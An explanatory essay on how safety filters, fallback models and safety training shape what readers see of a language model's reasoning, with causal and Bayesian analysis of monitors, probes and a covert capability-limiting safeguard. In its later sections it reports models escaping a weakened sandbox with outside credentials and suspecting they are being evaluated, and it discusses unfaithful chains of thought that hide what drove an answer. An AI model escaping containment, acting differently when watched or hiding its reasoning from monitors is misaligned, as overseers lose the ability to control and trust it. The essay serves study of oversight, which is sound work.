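# What filtered outputs reveal about a language model's reasoning

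## What stands between a model's reasoning and its reader?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again, building the answer one token at a time. Many of the products through which companies offer these models to the public contain a second model that checks what users ask, what the first model writes, or both. Engineers call this second model a guardrail, a safety classifier or a filter. It can withhold an answer, hand the request to a different model, or change the answer's wording before the user sees it.

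People who study, audit or use AI assistants often try to infer a language model's reasoning from text that another component has already handled. When an assistant declines a chemistry question, for example, the model may have read the question and written the refusal, or the question may never have reached the model. The wording can be identical in both cases, but only in the first is the refusal evidence of how the model reasons.

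### One request in five stages

In what follows, the *first model* is the language model that reasons and writes the answer. The *filter* is the second model, which reads a request or an answer and decides what happens to it. Suppose someone asks an assistant which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. In the simplest arrangement the request goes through five stages:

1. The *prompt*, *x*. This is the question plus whatever else the product puts in front of the model, such as the operator's standing instructions, earlier turns and retrieved documents.
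2. The *reasoning*, *r*: whatever the first model does between reading the prompt and answering it.
3. The *raw answer*, *y*, which is what the first model actually wrote.
4. The *verdict*, *v*. The filter reads some of the material above and returns, in the plainest case, "pass" or "block".
5. The *visible answer*, *o*, which is what the person receives. On a pass, *o* is the same text as *y*. On a block, *o* is something else, or nothing.

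The notation adapts one that Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, use to compare commercial filters. They write the raw answer as a random draw from the model, *y* ~ M(*y* | *x*), and the text that reaches the user as G(*y*), where G is the guardrail. A typical G computes a risk score for *y*, returns *y* unchanged if the score is at or below some threshold, and returns nothing otherwise. They keep G apart from M on purpose, so that they can measure the filter's effects without touching the model. (The team works for a guardrail vendor and its own product is in the comparison, but nothing in the notation depends on that.)

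Their formula is too simple because it treats *r* as part of M and gives the filter only *y* as input. Real filters may receive the prompt, the chain of thought or more. A more general form is *v* = F(*x*, *r*, *y*), where any of the three inputs may be missing for a given filter.

Filters can also act at different points. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) includes a minimal diagram of a deployed system with two optional filters, one before the model and one after it. An *input filter* acts before the first model runs, so its decision depends on *x* alone. If it blocks, the first model produces no *r* or *y*, so no answer is hidden. An *output filter* acts once the first model has begun to write, so if it blocks, there is a raw answer, or part of one, that the reader never sees.

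### Two things called reasoning

The letter *r* refers to both the model's *internal computation* and its *chain of thought*. The internal computation is the numerical processing inside the network that produces each token, and its intermediate numbers are called *activations*. The chain of thought is the reasoning that the model writes out in words before its answer.

A model can take internal steps that don't appear in any text. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave the model the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". Neither the phrase nor the answer contains the word "spider", but the researchers found an activation pattern linked to that word partway through the processing. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer became "6". If the original pattern had only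 accompanied the computation without contributing to it, replacing it would not have changed the answer.

The chain of thought does contribute, though not necessarily in the way it reads. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word before each reset. Formally, let S₀ be the user's input. At each step the network M takes the whole text so far and adds one token:

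Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means "append". Nothing else survives from one step to the next. (Models do cache earlier results for speed, but the cache holds nothing that M could not recompute from the text.) So the written tokens carry the state of the computation forward, and if someone changes them, the later steps change.

The text a model writes while reasoning can help it compute an answer without describing the computation. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which a formula gives each term from all the earlier ones. A program that computes the sixth term might write 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It needs the first five numbers to compute the sixth, but the formula isn't written anywhere in the list. Another program might write only every second value and recompute the missing ones each time. A third could add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten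 when it reads them back, so it would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and still arrive at 42. By analogy, a chain of thought can leave out steps, and its words may not play the role in the computation that an English reader would expect.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises mixed evidence on whether chains of thought faithfully explain a model's computation. In several experiments, models answered according to a hint in the prompt but never mentioned it in the chain of thought. In other work, models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. But chains of thought tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to get the task right. On this evidence, a worked calculation deserves more trust than a paragraph of deliberation before an easy yes or no. Levy and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are not faithful explanations of the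 computation, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

Most of a model's internal computation isn't reasoning in any ordinary sense. When Anthropic removed the word-linked patterns from Claude's processing, which made up less than a tenth of the internal activity, the model still wrote fluently and pulled facts out of passages about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) accordingly counts as reasoning only those hidden states that carry intermediate commitments relevant to the task.

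Wang also adds a rival explanation that both camps tend to overlook, which is the extra computation itself. On some tasks, models that write meaningless filler tokens before answering keep much of the benefit of a proper chain of thought, which suggests that the additional steps matter more there than their content. Wang still favors the hidden states as the default explanation, while allowing for exceptions on particular tasks, and concedes that few existing experiments hold the amount of computation fixed.

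*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between the internal states and their gradual expression in the written text, which seems the most useful way to connect the computation and the text. That relation can be close for one answer and loose for the next, so anyone making a claim about *r* has to specify whether it concerns the computation or the text.

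### What the second component can do

The simplest filter is a gate that can block a prompt. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested such systems in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. The gate reads the prompt and either forwards it unchanged or returns a fixed refusal string, in which case the first model never runs. Output filters act later and usually read more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an older Anthropic system with one classifier for prompts and another that saw only the answer. Because an answer can look harmless without its question, the team built an *exchange classifier*, which reads the prompt alone first, then reads the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes, while still having access to the prompt. Serious failures in adversarial testing fell from about 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand queries. The counts are small (13 failures and 2),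 and the two systems guarded different Claude models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a filter that reads a short policy, the prompt and the answer, and classifies the answer again at every token, using only the part written so far. Its policy counts an answer as unsafe if it opens with a refusal and then complies, which no filter could detect from the opening alone. Such filters can stop an answer partway through, after the reader has seen the beginning.

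A filter can react only to what it reads. Zhang and colleagues gave a text-only gate 100 harmful requests, and it blocked all of them. When they supplied the same words as images, it blocked none, because the images never reached it. Other filters use information from outside the conversation. OpenAI applies extra checks to some cybersecurity and biology requests, depending on the request and the account's recent activity. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra has a monitor that examines the model's chain of thought as well as its actions, and can pause or end a task already under way. Some filters are *probes*, small classifiers that read the language model's activations while it runs.

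Instead of returning a refusal, the product can send a blocked request to another, usually less capable, model, which is called *fallback*. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes two cases. If the classifier blocks before any output, the fallback model starts from the prompt. If it blocks while an answer is streaming to the user, the fallback model continues the partial answer, so *o* contains text from both models. The fallback model receives only the visible text written so far, not the chain of thought that led to it. If the product does not stream, the API drops the partial answer and the fallback model starts over.

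For about an hour after a fallback in a conversation, Anthropic's system keeps a record of which model took over and may send later turns directly to that model. The first model does not run on those turns, even if the new question is about something else. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes similar rerouting for flagged requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Both companies have ways of labelling the switch.

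Some components read the text a model has already produced and replace it with different text, such as a rewrite or a summary. The crudest example is DeepSeek's official app, whose server-side filters, according to Lin, interrupt or overwrite answers on politically sensitive topics. ECSO, one of the defences in the study by Zhang and colleagues, re-checks a request using a caption of the attached image and can have the answer regenerated.

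Many readers receive the chain of thought as a *reasoning summary*, a condensed version that a second model writes. Anthropic offers developers summarised reasoning on request, and uses a classifier to decline prompts that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer.

A filter can also **choose among drafts** that the first model produces over several runs. SemanticSmooth, another defence that Zhang and colleagues examined, collects answers to several paraphrases of the prompt and uses a majority-vote judge to pick one. This intervention is easy to overlook because every word of the visible answer comes from the first model. The reader doesn't see the rejected drafts, which may have been quite different.

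A component can also alter the first model's processing. A prompt sanitiser such as SAGE, also in Zhang and colleagues' study, modifies *x* before the first model reads it, so the model reasons about a slightly different question from the one the user asked. A more direct method is to edit activations while the model is running, as Anthropic's researchers did in a laboratory experiment when they turned "spider" into "ant". Cunningham and colleagues list feeding classifier signals into token sampling as future work for deployed filters.

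### Safety training is not a filter

A model can also refuse because of its training, without any filter. Developers first train a network on a very large body of text, then train it further on example answers and on human preferences between answers (the latter is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). This later training is partly meant to make the model decline certain requests. Because the result is a refusal either way, many people think of the training as another filter, a removable censor on top of a neutral model.

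Lin's paper describes six misconceptions, including the idea that safety training works like an external filter. Fine-tuning and RLHF change the model's distribution over answers by updating its *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how the network behaves and also hold its knowledge and skills. Switching off an external filter reveals the raw answer *y* that it withheld, but when a safety-trained model refuses, the refusal is itself the raw answer, with no other answer hidden beneath it. Undoing the training wouldn't reveal a neutral model either, because the text it originally learned from had its own slants and omissions.

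Changing a model's weights can reverse some effects of training. DeepSeek-R1, a model whose weights anyone can download, has some of its political censorship in the weights and some in the filters of the official app. Running the model outside the app removes only the app's filters. To reduce the remaining censorship, independent groups changed the weights through further training or targeted editing, and they report fewer political refusals with reasoning ability largely intact. Lin's test for telling the two mechanisms apart is to compare versions of a model with and without the fine-tuning while the external filters stay fixed. Outsiders cannot run that test on a model whose weights are secret, and most commercial products use both mechanisms. OpenAI, for instance, trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests and separately runs automated classifiers to detect suspicious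 cyber activity.

### "I can't help with that"

Suppose an assistant replies with only this sentence. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three forms in which developers who build on Claude through Anthropic's interface can receive a refusal. A refusal the model wrote arrives as ordinary text, a classifier's block arrives as a special stop code, and an input that fails validation arrives as an error. Anthropic sends a short explanation with the stop code if the block falls under a named policy category. The developer can display that explanation or write a different message, so the sentence on the screen may come from neither model. The first model wrote it in only four of the ten histories below.

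| What happened | What the first model wrote | Who composed the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training led the first model to refuse, and the filter passed the refusal | The sentence itself | The first model |
| The operator's instructions in the prompt ruled out the topic | The sentence itself | The first model |
| A sanitiser changed the prompt, and the first model refused the changed version | The sentence itself | The first model |
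| A judge picked a refusing draft over others that answered | Several drafts | The first model |
| An input filter blocked the request | Nothing | The developer or the provider |
| An output filter stopped the answer partway and the app discarded it | Part of an answer | The developer or the provider |
| An output filter overwrote a finished answer | A whole answer | The provider |
| The filter blocked the request, and the fallback model then refused in its own words | Nothing, or part of an answer | The fallback model |
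| An earlier turn had triggered fallback, so this one went straight to the other model | Nothing on this turn | The fallback model |
| The input failed a validation check, and the app shows one message for every failure | Nothing | The developer |

Several of these histories can also occur in sequence within a single request. A developer using Anthropic's interface can name up to three fallback models. If the original model and all three fallbacks decline, the interface returns only the last refusal, so the reader may see one refusal when there were four.

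## Does a filter change the reasoning, or only what is seen of it?

If a filter reads an answer only after the first model has finished writing it, the filter can't change the reasoning behind that answer, because the reasoning is already over. This is almost a truism, but many deployed filters break one of its conditions, and writing it out as equations lets us see which one.

### A filter that waits for the finished answer

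Take one request, a first model whose weights stay fixed, and a filter that waits for the complete answer. The reasoning *r* and the raw answer *y* depend on the prompt *x*, the weights θ, and the random draws *U* that software makes when it picks each token:

(*r*, *y*) = g(*x*, θ, *U*)

*v* = F(*x*, *r*, *y*)

*o* = *y* if *v* is "pass", and other text or nothing if *v* is "block"

Equations like these form a *structural causal model*, in which each line gives the direct causes of one quantity. To remove the filter, we delete the line for *v* and set *o* = *y*. The line for *r* and *y* contains neither *v* nor *o*, so this can change only the visible answer. The same *x*, θ and *U* still give the same reasoning and raw answer, token for token.

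To rerun a model with "the same random draws", one has to separate the chance from the model. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) does this with a procedure called the Gumbel-max trick. The network gives every token *w* in its vocabulary a score ℓ(*w*), called a logit. Software draws a separate noise value *U*(*w*) for each token from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution), adds it to the logit, and picks the token with the largest sum:

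next token = the *w* that maximises ℓ(*w*) + *U*(*w*)

Each token has the same probability as in ordinary sampling, but all the randomness now comes from the noise values, which software can store and reuse.

Suppose the answer about household cleaners has reached "never mix bleach with", and only two tokens are possible. "Ammonia" has a logit of 2.0 and "vinegar" 1.0, so the model would write "ammonia" about 73% of the time. On this run, the noise values are 0.3 and 1.9, which bring the totals to 2.3 and 2.9, so the model writes "vinegar". If we remove the output filter and replay the noise, the logits are still 2.0 and 1.0, and the model writes "vinegar" again. But if a component had raised the logit for "ammonia" to 3.0 by altering the prompt, the same noise would have produced "ammonia", and every later token would have followed a different text.

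Researchers already use replays of this kind. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) takes the noise behind a piece of student writing, changes the target score in the prompt, and replays the noise to produce a version of the piece at a different standard.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) distinguishes *interventions*, which change the system and let chance run again, from *counterfactuals*, which concern how one particular text would have come out under the change. Adding a filter that acts only on the finished answer changes neither the distribution of reasoning (the interventional result) nor any individual piece of reasoning (the counterfactual result). The counterfactual result is more useful for investigating a single blocked answer, because it means the hidden reasoning happened just as it would have without the filter.

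Counterfactuals about language models usually depend on how one models the noise. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that under the Gumbel-max trick, a replay always makes the token that actually occurred more likely than a fresh run would. A replayed text may therefore resemble the original partly because of the method. The choice of method doesn't matter for the finished answer, because the logits never change and any sampler that gets the same logits and the same draws picks the same token. (Parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the rounding occasionally changes a close choice, but this happens with or without a filter.) The method does matter for components that change the prompt or the model.

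A filter can run while a model is still generating without changing its reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a cybersecurity safeguard with two stages. A probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. Reading activations doesn't alter them, so the probe adds nothing to the equation for *r* and *y*. The reasoning changes only if the filter stops the monitored model or if the filter's output becomes an input to that model. If the developer later trains the monitored model on the filter's classifications, θ changes and the argument doesn't carry over to the new weights.

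### Filters that stop the model

If an input filter blocks a request, the first model never runs, and the refusal on the screen doesn't help show what it would have written. When the filter passes the request unchanged, the model's reasoning is the same as it would have been without the filter.

A probe reads the first model's activations, so it can flag text only after that model has started processing it. A block that arrives before any output may therefore follow some internal computation, even though the model hasn't written any of its chain of thought.

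Text the user didn't type may also trigger the block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the company's classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. In a long task, these checks can run again each time new material arrives.

If a filter stops an answer after token *k*, the first *k* tokens are identical to those of an unfiltered run, because each token depends only on the text before it. The model never generates the rest, so no record of it exists. If a product instead overwrites a finished answer, the provider could in principle recover the whole text from its logs.

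When a filter blocks an answer partway through, the amount of reasoning lost depends on where the model reasons. If it writes a chain of thought before answering, the block usually cuts only the answer. But models also reason while answering. A model might list a procedure, then notice the danger a paragraph later and retract it. If the filter stops the text after the list, the record shows the model giving dangerous instructions without hesitation, and no one can check whether it would have retracted them.

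### Text that comes back as input

All of this concerns a single turn. In a conversation, the product normally builds the next prompt from the text so far, and that text contains the visible answer. If *u* is the user's next message, the second turn is

(*r*₂, *y*₂) = g(*x* ⊕ *o* ⊕ *u*, θ, *U*₂)

where ⊕ again means "append". The filter's verdict decided what *o* was, so the verdict is now one of the causes of *r*₂. It had no effect on the first turn's reasoning and may have a large effect on the second's.

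Suppose the first model answers the cleaning question with three mixtures to avoid, but the filter blocks the answer and the user sees a refusal. The user then asks, "Which one is the worst?" The conversation the first model now reads contains the refusal but not the list, so it might ask what the user means, or decline again to stay consistent with the earlier turn. If it declines, a reader who sees two refusals might conclude that the model is strongly inclined to refuse questions on this topic. But the first refusal came from the filter, and the model probably wrote the second because of the first.

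With fallback, another model's answer replaces the missing one. If a user of Anthropic's apps switches back to Claude Opus 5 after a fallback, Opus 5 continues from an answer that Opus 4.8 wrote. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the newer Fable 5.2 sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5, so a conversation with blocked requests in both subjects could contain text from three models.

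The blocked request also stays in the conversation, so Anthropic warns users that switching back may trigger the same safeguard again and suggests editing the earlier message before retrying. A user who follows this advice changes the prompt, so the filter affects later reasoning partly through the user's edit. Someone reading only the two models' logs couldn't tell why the wording changed.

A filter affects reasoning more directly in an *agent*, a model that works through a task by issuing actions and reading the results. If the filter blocks an action, the agent reads a refusal or an error message and plans its next step around it, possibly dozens of times in one task. If the product switches to another model instead, that model continues from the half-finished work.

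Anthropic has figures for that second arrangement. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5, the version for the general public, has extra safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard triggered, and Opus 4.8 carried out the rest of the task. Opus 4.8 working alone scored 82.7%.

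If the safeguard had triggered at random, and Opus 4.8 had done as well when taking over as when starting fresh, a simple weighted average would put Fable 5's score at about 86.9%. The actual score was 2.6 points lower. Taking over another model's unfinished work may be harder than starting from scratch, or the safeguard may have triggered mostly on the harder tasks. With only 89 tasks, the gap may also be chance. The last part of about a fifth of those transcripts contains no reasoning by Fable 5, although the score is attributed to it.

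Models also differ widely in what they do after meeting a barrier. Help Net Security describes a test in which Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. Most of the test's more than 1,800 scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. When a sandbox refuses an action, the agent receives the refusal as text to reason about, just as it would if a second model had refused. An unrestricted agent would have nothing to escape from, so the behaviour requires both a barrier and a model inclined to look for a way round it.

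### A model that knows about the filter

An operator might tell the first model in its standing instructions that a classifier will check its answers. That statement is part of *x*, so it can change the reasoning even if the filter never blocks anything or doesn't exist.

Anthropic's system card has some indirect evidence on this question. Staff gave Claude models internal documentation about one planned safeguard and interviewed them about it, and Mythos 5 raised several concerns. This shows that the model can reason about a safeguard when someone describes it and asks for an opinion, but it doesn't show that the knowledge affects its work on a chemistry question. In a separate experiment in coding environments, researchers edited Mythos 5's activations to reduce its internal awareness of being graded, and the way it communicated changed. This evidence is more relevant because the model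 was working on a task rather than discussing its circumstances. However, a filter withholds answers rather than scoring them, so a model could respond differently to a filter than to a grader.

A direct test would use the same prompts, half of them with a line saying that answers are screened, and put the same filter (or none) behind all of them. Any difference in the raw answers would then come from that line. The test would still miss a model that guesses it is being screened without being told. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

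### The invisible safeguard in Claude Fable 5

A classifier can also trigger a change to the first model's own processing. Anthropic released a product with such a safeguard in June 2026 and replaced it after two days of protest.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it told users that Opus 4.8 would instead answer some queries, those on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. Users would see a notice each time. According to the announcement, these safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

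The 319-page system card described another safeguard, for requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, copied the original wording. It gave as examples the building of pretraining pipelines (the software for a model's first and largest round of training), distributed training infrastructure, and the design of machine-learning chips. For these requests Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Fable 5 itself would answer, with its effectiveness deliberately limited, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic named three possible methods:

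- **Prompt modification** changes *x*. The model receives an altered request, or extra instructions that the user didn't write.
- **Steering vectors** are lists of numbers that software adds to the activations while the model runs, to push its processing in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small set of weights in place of the whole network. A product can keep such a set ready and switch it on for flagged requests, so that θ is different for those requests and the original weights stay as they were for everyone else.

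Each of the three methods changes the logits. If we removed the safeguard and replayed the same sampling noise, the model could pick a different token early on and then build a different chain of thought and answer. Anthropic introduced the list with "such as", which leaves open which methods it launched, but in the current system card it describes the first version as a runtime modification of Claude's capabilities.

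The best evidence that the model's reasoning changed comes from early prototypes of the safeguard, which caused what Anthropic calls "repeated reasoning failures", along with apparent distress. Anthropic then tracked signs of distress and reports that the launched version produced no more of them than the model showed without the safeguard. This doesn't show how often the launched version made the model reason badly. The safeguard was meant to make the model less effective, so some damage to the reasoning would have been a sign that it worked.

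Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This overall average is a poor measure of the effect on the safeguard's targets. If all the affected traffic had come from 0.1% of organisations, each sending an average amount, the safeguard would have affected 30% of their requests. Companies that train large models probably send much more than average, which would lower the share, but it could still have been far above 0.03%.

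Some news reports confused this safeguard with the others. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* said that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that the documentation didn't disclose the restriction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, also described a silent switch to a less capable model. The original system card contradicts both accounts. The difference matters because a poor answer after a switch is evidence about Opus 4.8, whereas under the safeguard Anthropic described, Fable 5 wrote the poor answer with its processing altered. An outside researcher testing Fable 5 on chip design that week could have measured the effect of the interference and reported it as a limit of the model. Seeing the chain of thought might not have helped, since the altered model would have written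 that too.

Critics objected partly to the secrecy and partly to the restriction itself. On the secrecy, Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned", and that he could no longer trust it in his own field. He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used an open classifier, as it had for biology. His complaint about trust is strong, but "misaligned" wrongly blames the model. Anthropic added the limit at runtime, which doesn't make Mythos 5, a model with the same underlying weights, any less aligned.

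*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) distinguishes a silent safeguard from an undisclosed one. Anthropic had published the policy and concealed only its individual uses. The essay raises the concern that a company might next conceal the policy as well.

Other critics would have objected to an open restriction too. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the "secret sabotage" supported the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led work on an AI scientist at Anthropic, complained that the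 limits would hold back medical research that relies on AI.

Anthropic had given two reasons for the restriction. First, it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. Second, its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical limit would hinder those most willing to break the ban. A spokesperson also cited national security to Quiroz-Gutierrez, saying the company didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips.

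Anthropic had a more practical reason for secrecy, which it explained in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which let the company ship quickly with very few false positives. This engineering argument is coherent, but it accounts only for harmless requests that the safeguard would wrongly catch, and not for the harm to users whose answers were never altered but who had no way of knowing that.

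Anthropic began to reverse its decision the day after the launch. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic announced that from that week flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that developers using its API would receive a reason for each refusal. On June 11 it revised the system card to match. It kept the restriction, though. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Opus 5.5 now has similar classifiers for a small set of tasks, such as writing low-level code for certain AI chips, and falls back to Opus 5.

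The replacement used the open classifier that Lambert had asked for, but Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Some harmless requests would then get none of Fable 5's reasoning, and users would be notified when this happened.

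## What does a single answer reveal once it has passed a filter?

If a filter reads only the prompt and the finished answer, knowing that an answer passed adds nothing to what its text already shows about the model's reasoning. A user who knows that an assistant's answers go through a safety check may mistakenly take a visible answer as a sign that the model's reasoning was sound too.

The proof is short. For a reader who knows the prompt *x*, the answer *y* and the fact that it passed, Bayes' rule gives the probability of any particular reasoning *r*:

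P(*r* | *x*, *y*, pass) = P(*r* | *x*, *y*) × P(pass | *x*, *r*, *y*) / P(pass | *x*, *y*)

If the verdict depends only on *x* and *y*, then once those are fixed, the reasoning makes no difference to the chance of a pass. The two pass probabilities are equal and cancel, which leaves

P(*r* | *x*, *y*, pass) = P(*r* | *x*, *y*)

Suppose the assistant answers the question about household cleaners with "Never mix bleach with ammonia." The model may have recalled the whole warning, or it may have worked out which gas the mixture gives off. A filter that checks only the text gives the same result in both cases, so passing it isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

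This is a special case of a theorem about *selection bias*, the distortion that arises when an analyst sees only some of the data. Bareinboim and colleagues proved the theorem in 2014, and *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) summarises it. Under standard assumptions, the selected data give the right distribution of a target variable given another variable if and only if the target is independent of the selection given that other variable. Here the target is the reasoning, the selection is passing the filter, and the other variable is the prompt and answer together.

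The result doesn't establish how much an answer reveals about the reasoning behind it. P(*r* | *x*, *y*) may be spread over many lines of reasoning, and learning that the answer passed doesn't narrow it. The result also doesn't apply to someone who hasn't read the answer. An auditor whose log contains only the prompt and the word "passed" does learn something about the reasoning, because some lines of reasoning lead to blocked answers more often than others. Filtering also changes which answers reach readers, which matters for anyone drawing conclusions from many answers.

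### What has to be true

The visible answer has to be the raw answer. If a component rewrites answers, several raw answers may end up as the same visible text *o*, and the reader has to average over them:

P(*r* | *x*, *o*) = Σ P(*r* | *x*, *y*) × P(*y* | *x*, *o*), summed over every raw answer *y* that could have become *o*

A filter that rewrites answers might turn a confident warning and a hesitant one into the same neutral sentence. A reader who sees only that sentence can't tell whether the original was hesitant, and so loses evidence about the model's reasoning.

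The first model also has to have written the text. After a fallback, whatever the replacement model wrote is evidence about the replacement's reasoning.

The reader must also know everything in the prompt that the filter reads. For example, a medical product's hidden instructions may or may not include the line "users of this service are nurses", and its filter might pass detailed dosages only if the line is there. A user who receives a detailed dosage can infer that the line is probably in the prompt and that the model probably took it into account. The user learns something about the reasoning, but only because the pass reveals part of the prompt.

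Some complications don't change what an answer reveals about the model's reasoning. The verdict can be partly random, or depend on facts from outside the conversation, such as the account's recent activity, as long as those facts don't also reach the model. The judge can also pick one of several drafts by its wording, as long as all the drafts answer the same prompt. The judge affects which text the user gets, but given that text, each line of reasoning is as likely as it would have been in a single unfiltered run.

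### A filter that reads the reasoning

The cancellation fails if the filter reads the chain of thought and the reader does not. In an invented example, a given text comes from reasoning of type B 20% of the time, and from type A otherwise. Type A might be a chain of thought that simply recalls the safety advice. Type B might first consider explaining how to produce the gas and then drop the idea. The answers are identical word for word, but the filter passes 99% of the type A cases and only 30% of the type B cases. In 1,000 occurrences of this text, the numbers would be:

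| | Type A | Type B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Passed | 792 | 60 | 852 |
| Blocked | 8 | 140 | 148 |

After an answer passes, the probability of type B is 0.06/0.852, or about 7%. A text-only filter that passed 852 of the 1,000 would on average pass the same proportion of each type, so type B would stay at 20%.

The size of the shift depends on the ratio between the two pass rates:

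odds of B after a pass = odds of B before × P(pass | B) / P(pass | A)

where every term is for the same *x* and *y*. The odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the ratio 0.30/0.99 brings them down to about 0.076. The filter's general strictness hardly matters. If it passed 10% of type A and 3% of type B, it would block nearly everything, and a pass would still leave type B at about 7%.

The pass rates must be those for this particular text, which developers rarely measure. Suppose a filter catches 70% of type B reasoning in a benchmark, but only because type B usually leads to a more dangerous answer. When both types produce the same harmless sentence, this filter can't separate them. A reader who used the benchmark figure would wrongly conclude that type B had become unlikely.

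Grünwald and Halpern (2014) discuss a well-known version of the problem, the Monty Hall puzzle, in *Updating Probabilities*. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat. The other closed door now has a two-thirds chance of hiding the car, but many people give the two closed doors equal chances. They would be right if the host had opened a door at random and happened to find a goat. But this host avoids the car, so he opens this particular door half the time if the car is behind the contestant's door, and every time if it is behind the other closed door. Grünwald and Halpern argue that people go wrong by conditioning on the fact they were shown and ignoring the procedure that led to it. They add that the probabilities describing the procedure aren't always clear. For a filter, they usually aren't clear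 to anyone outside the company that runs it.

Real models do give acceptable answers after unacceptable reasoning. *SafeChain* (2025) reports separate safety judgements of the chain of thought and the answer for two sets of responses. In one set, 22.4% of all responses combined an unsafe chain of thought with a safe answer, and 41.1% were safe in both. In the other set, the figures were 8.1% and 49.0%. About 35% of the safe answers in the first set and 14% in the second therefore followed unsafe reasoning, compared with the invented figure of 20%. With the invented pass rates, these proportions would fall to about 14% and 5% among answers that passed the filter. These are averages over many different answers, though, and the proportion for any single text could be very different.

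This kind of selection is hard to undo. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) notes that causal effects on an outcome can't be recovered from selected data if the outcome is directly connected to the selection. A filter that reads the reasoning creates that connection. The example avoids the problem only because it supplies the pass rates, which can't be worked out from the passed answers alone.

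### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has described a filter whose decisions depend partly on activations. The filter, Constitutional Classifiers++, guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Cunningham et al., January 2026).

The exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt, needed about 50% more computation than the older pair of separate classifiers. To save money, the team put a model about a third of the size in front of it. The smaller model read everything and passed about 10% of the traffic on to the larger one. This arrangement, called a *cascade*, can use a fairly inaccurate first stage, because a false alarm there only means that the larger model checks the exchange too.

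In the final version, a *linear probe* replaces the smaller model. At each token, it multiplies each of the language model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The research version used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging over recent tokens keeps a single odd word from triggering the filter. The probe adds little computation because the language model has already computed the activations. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

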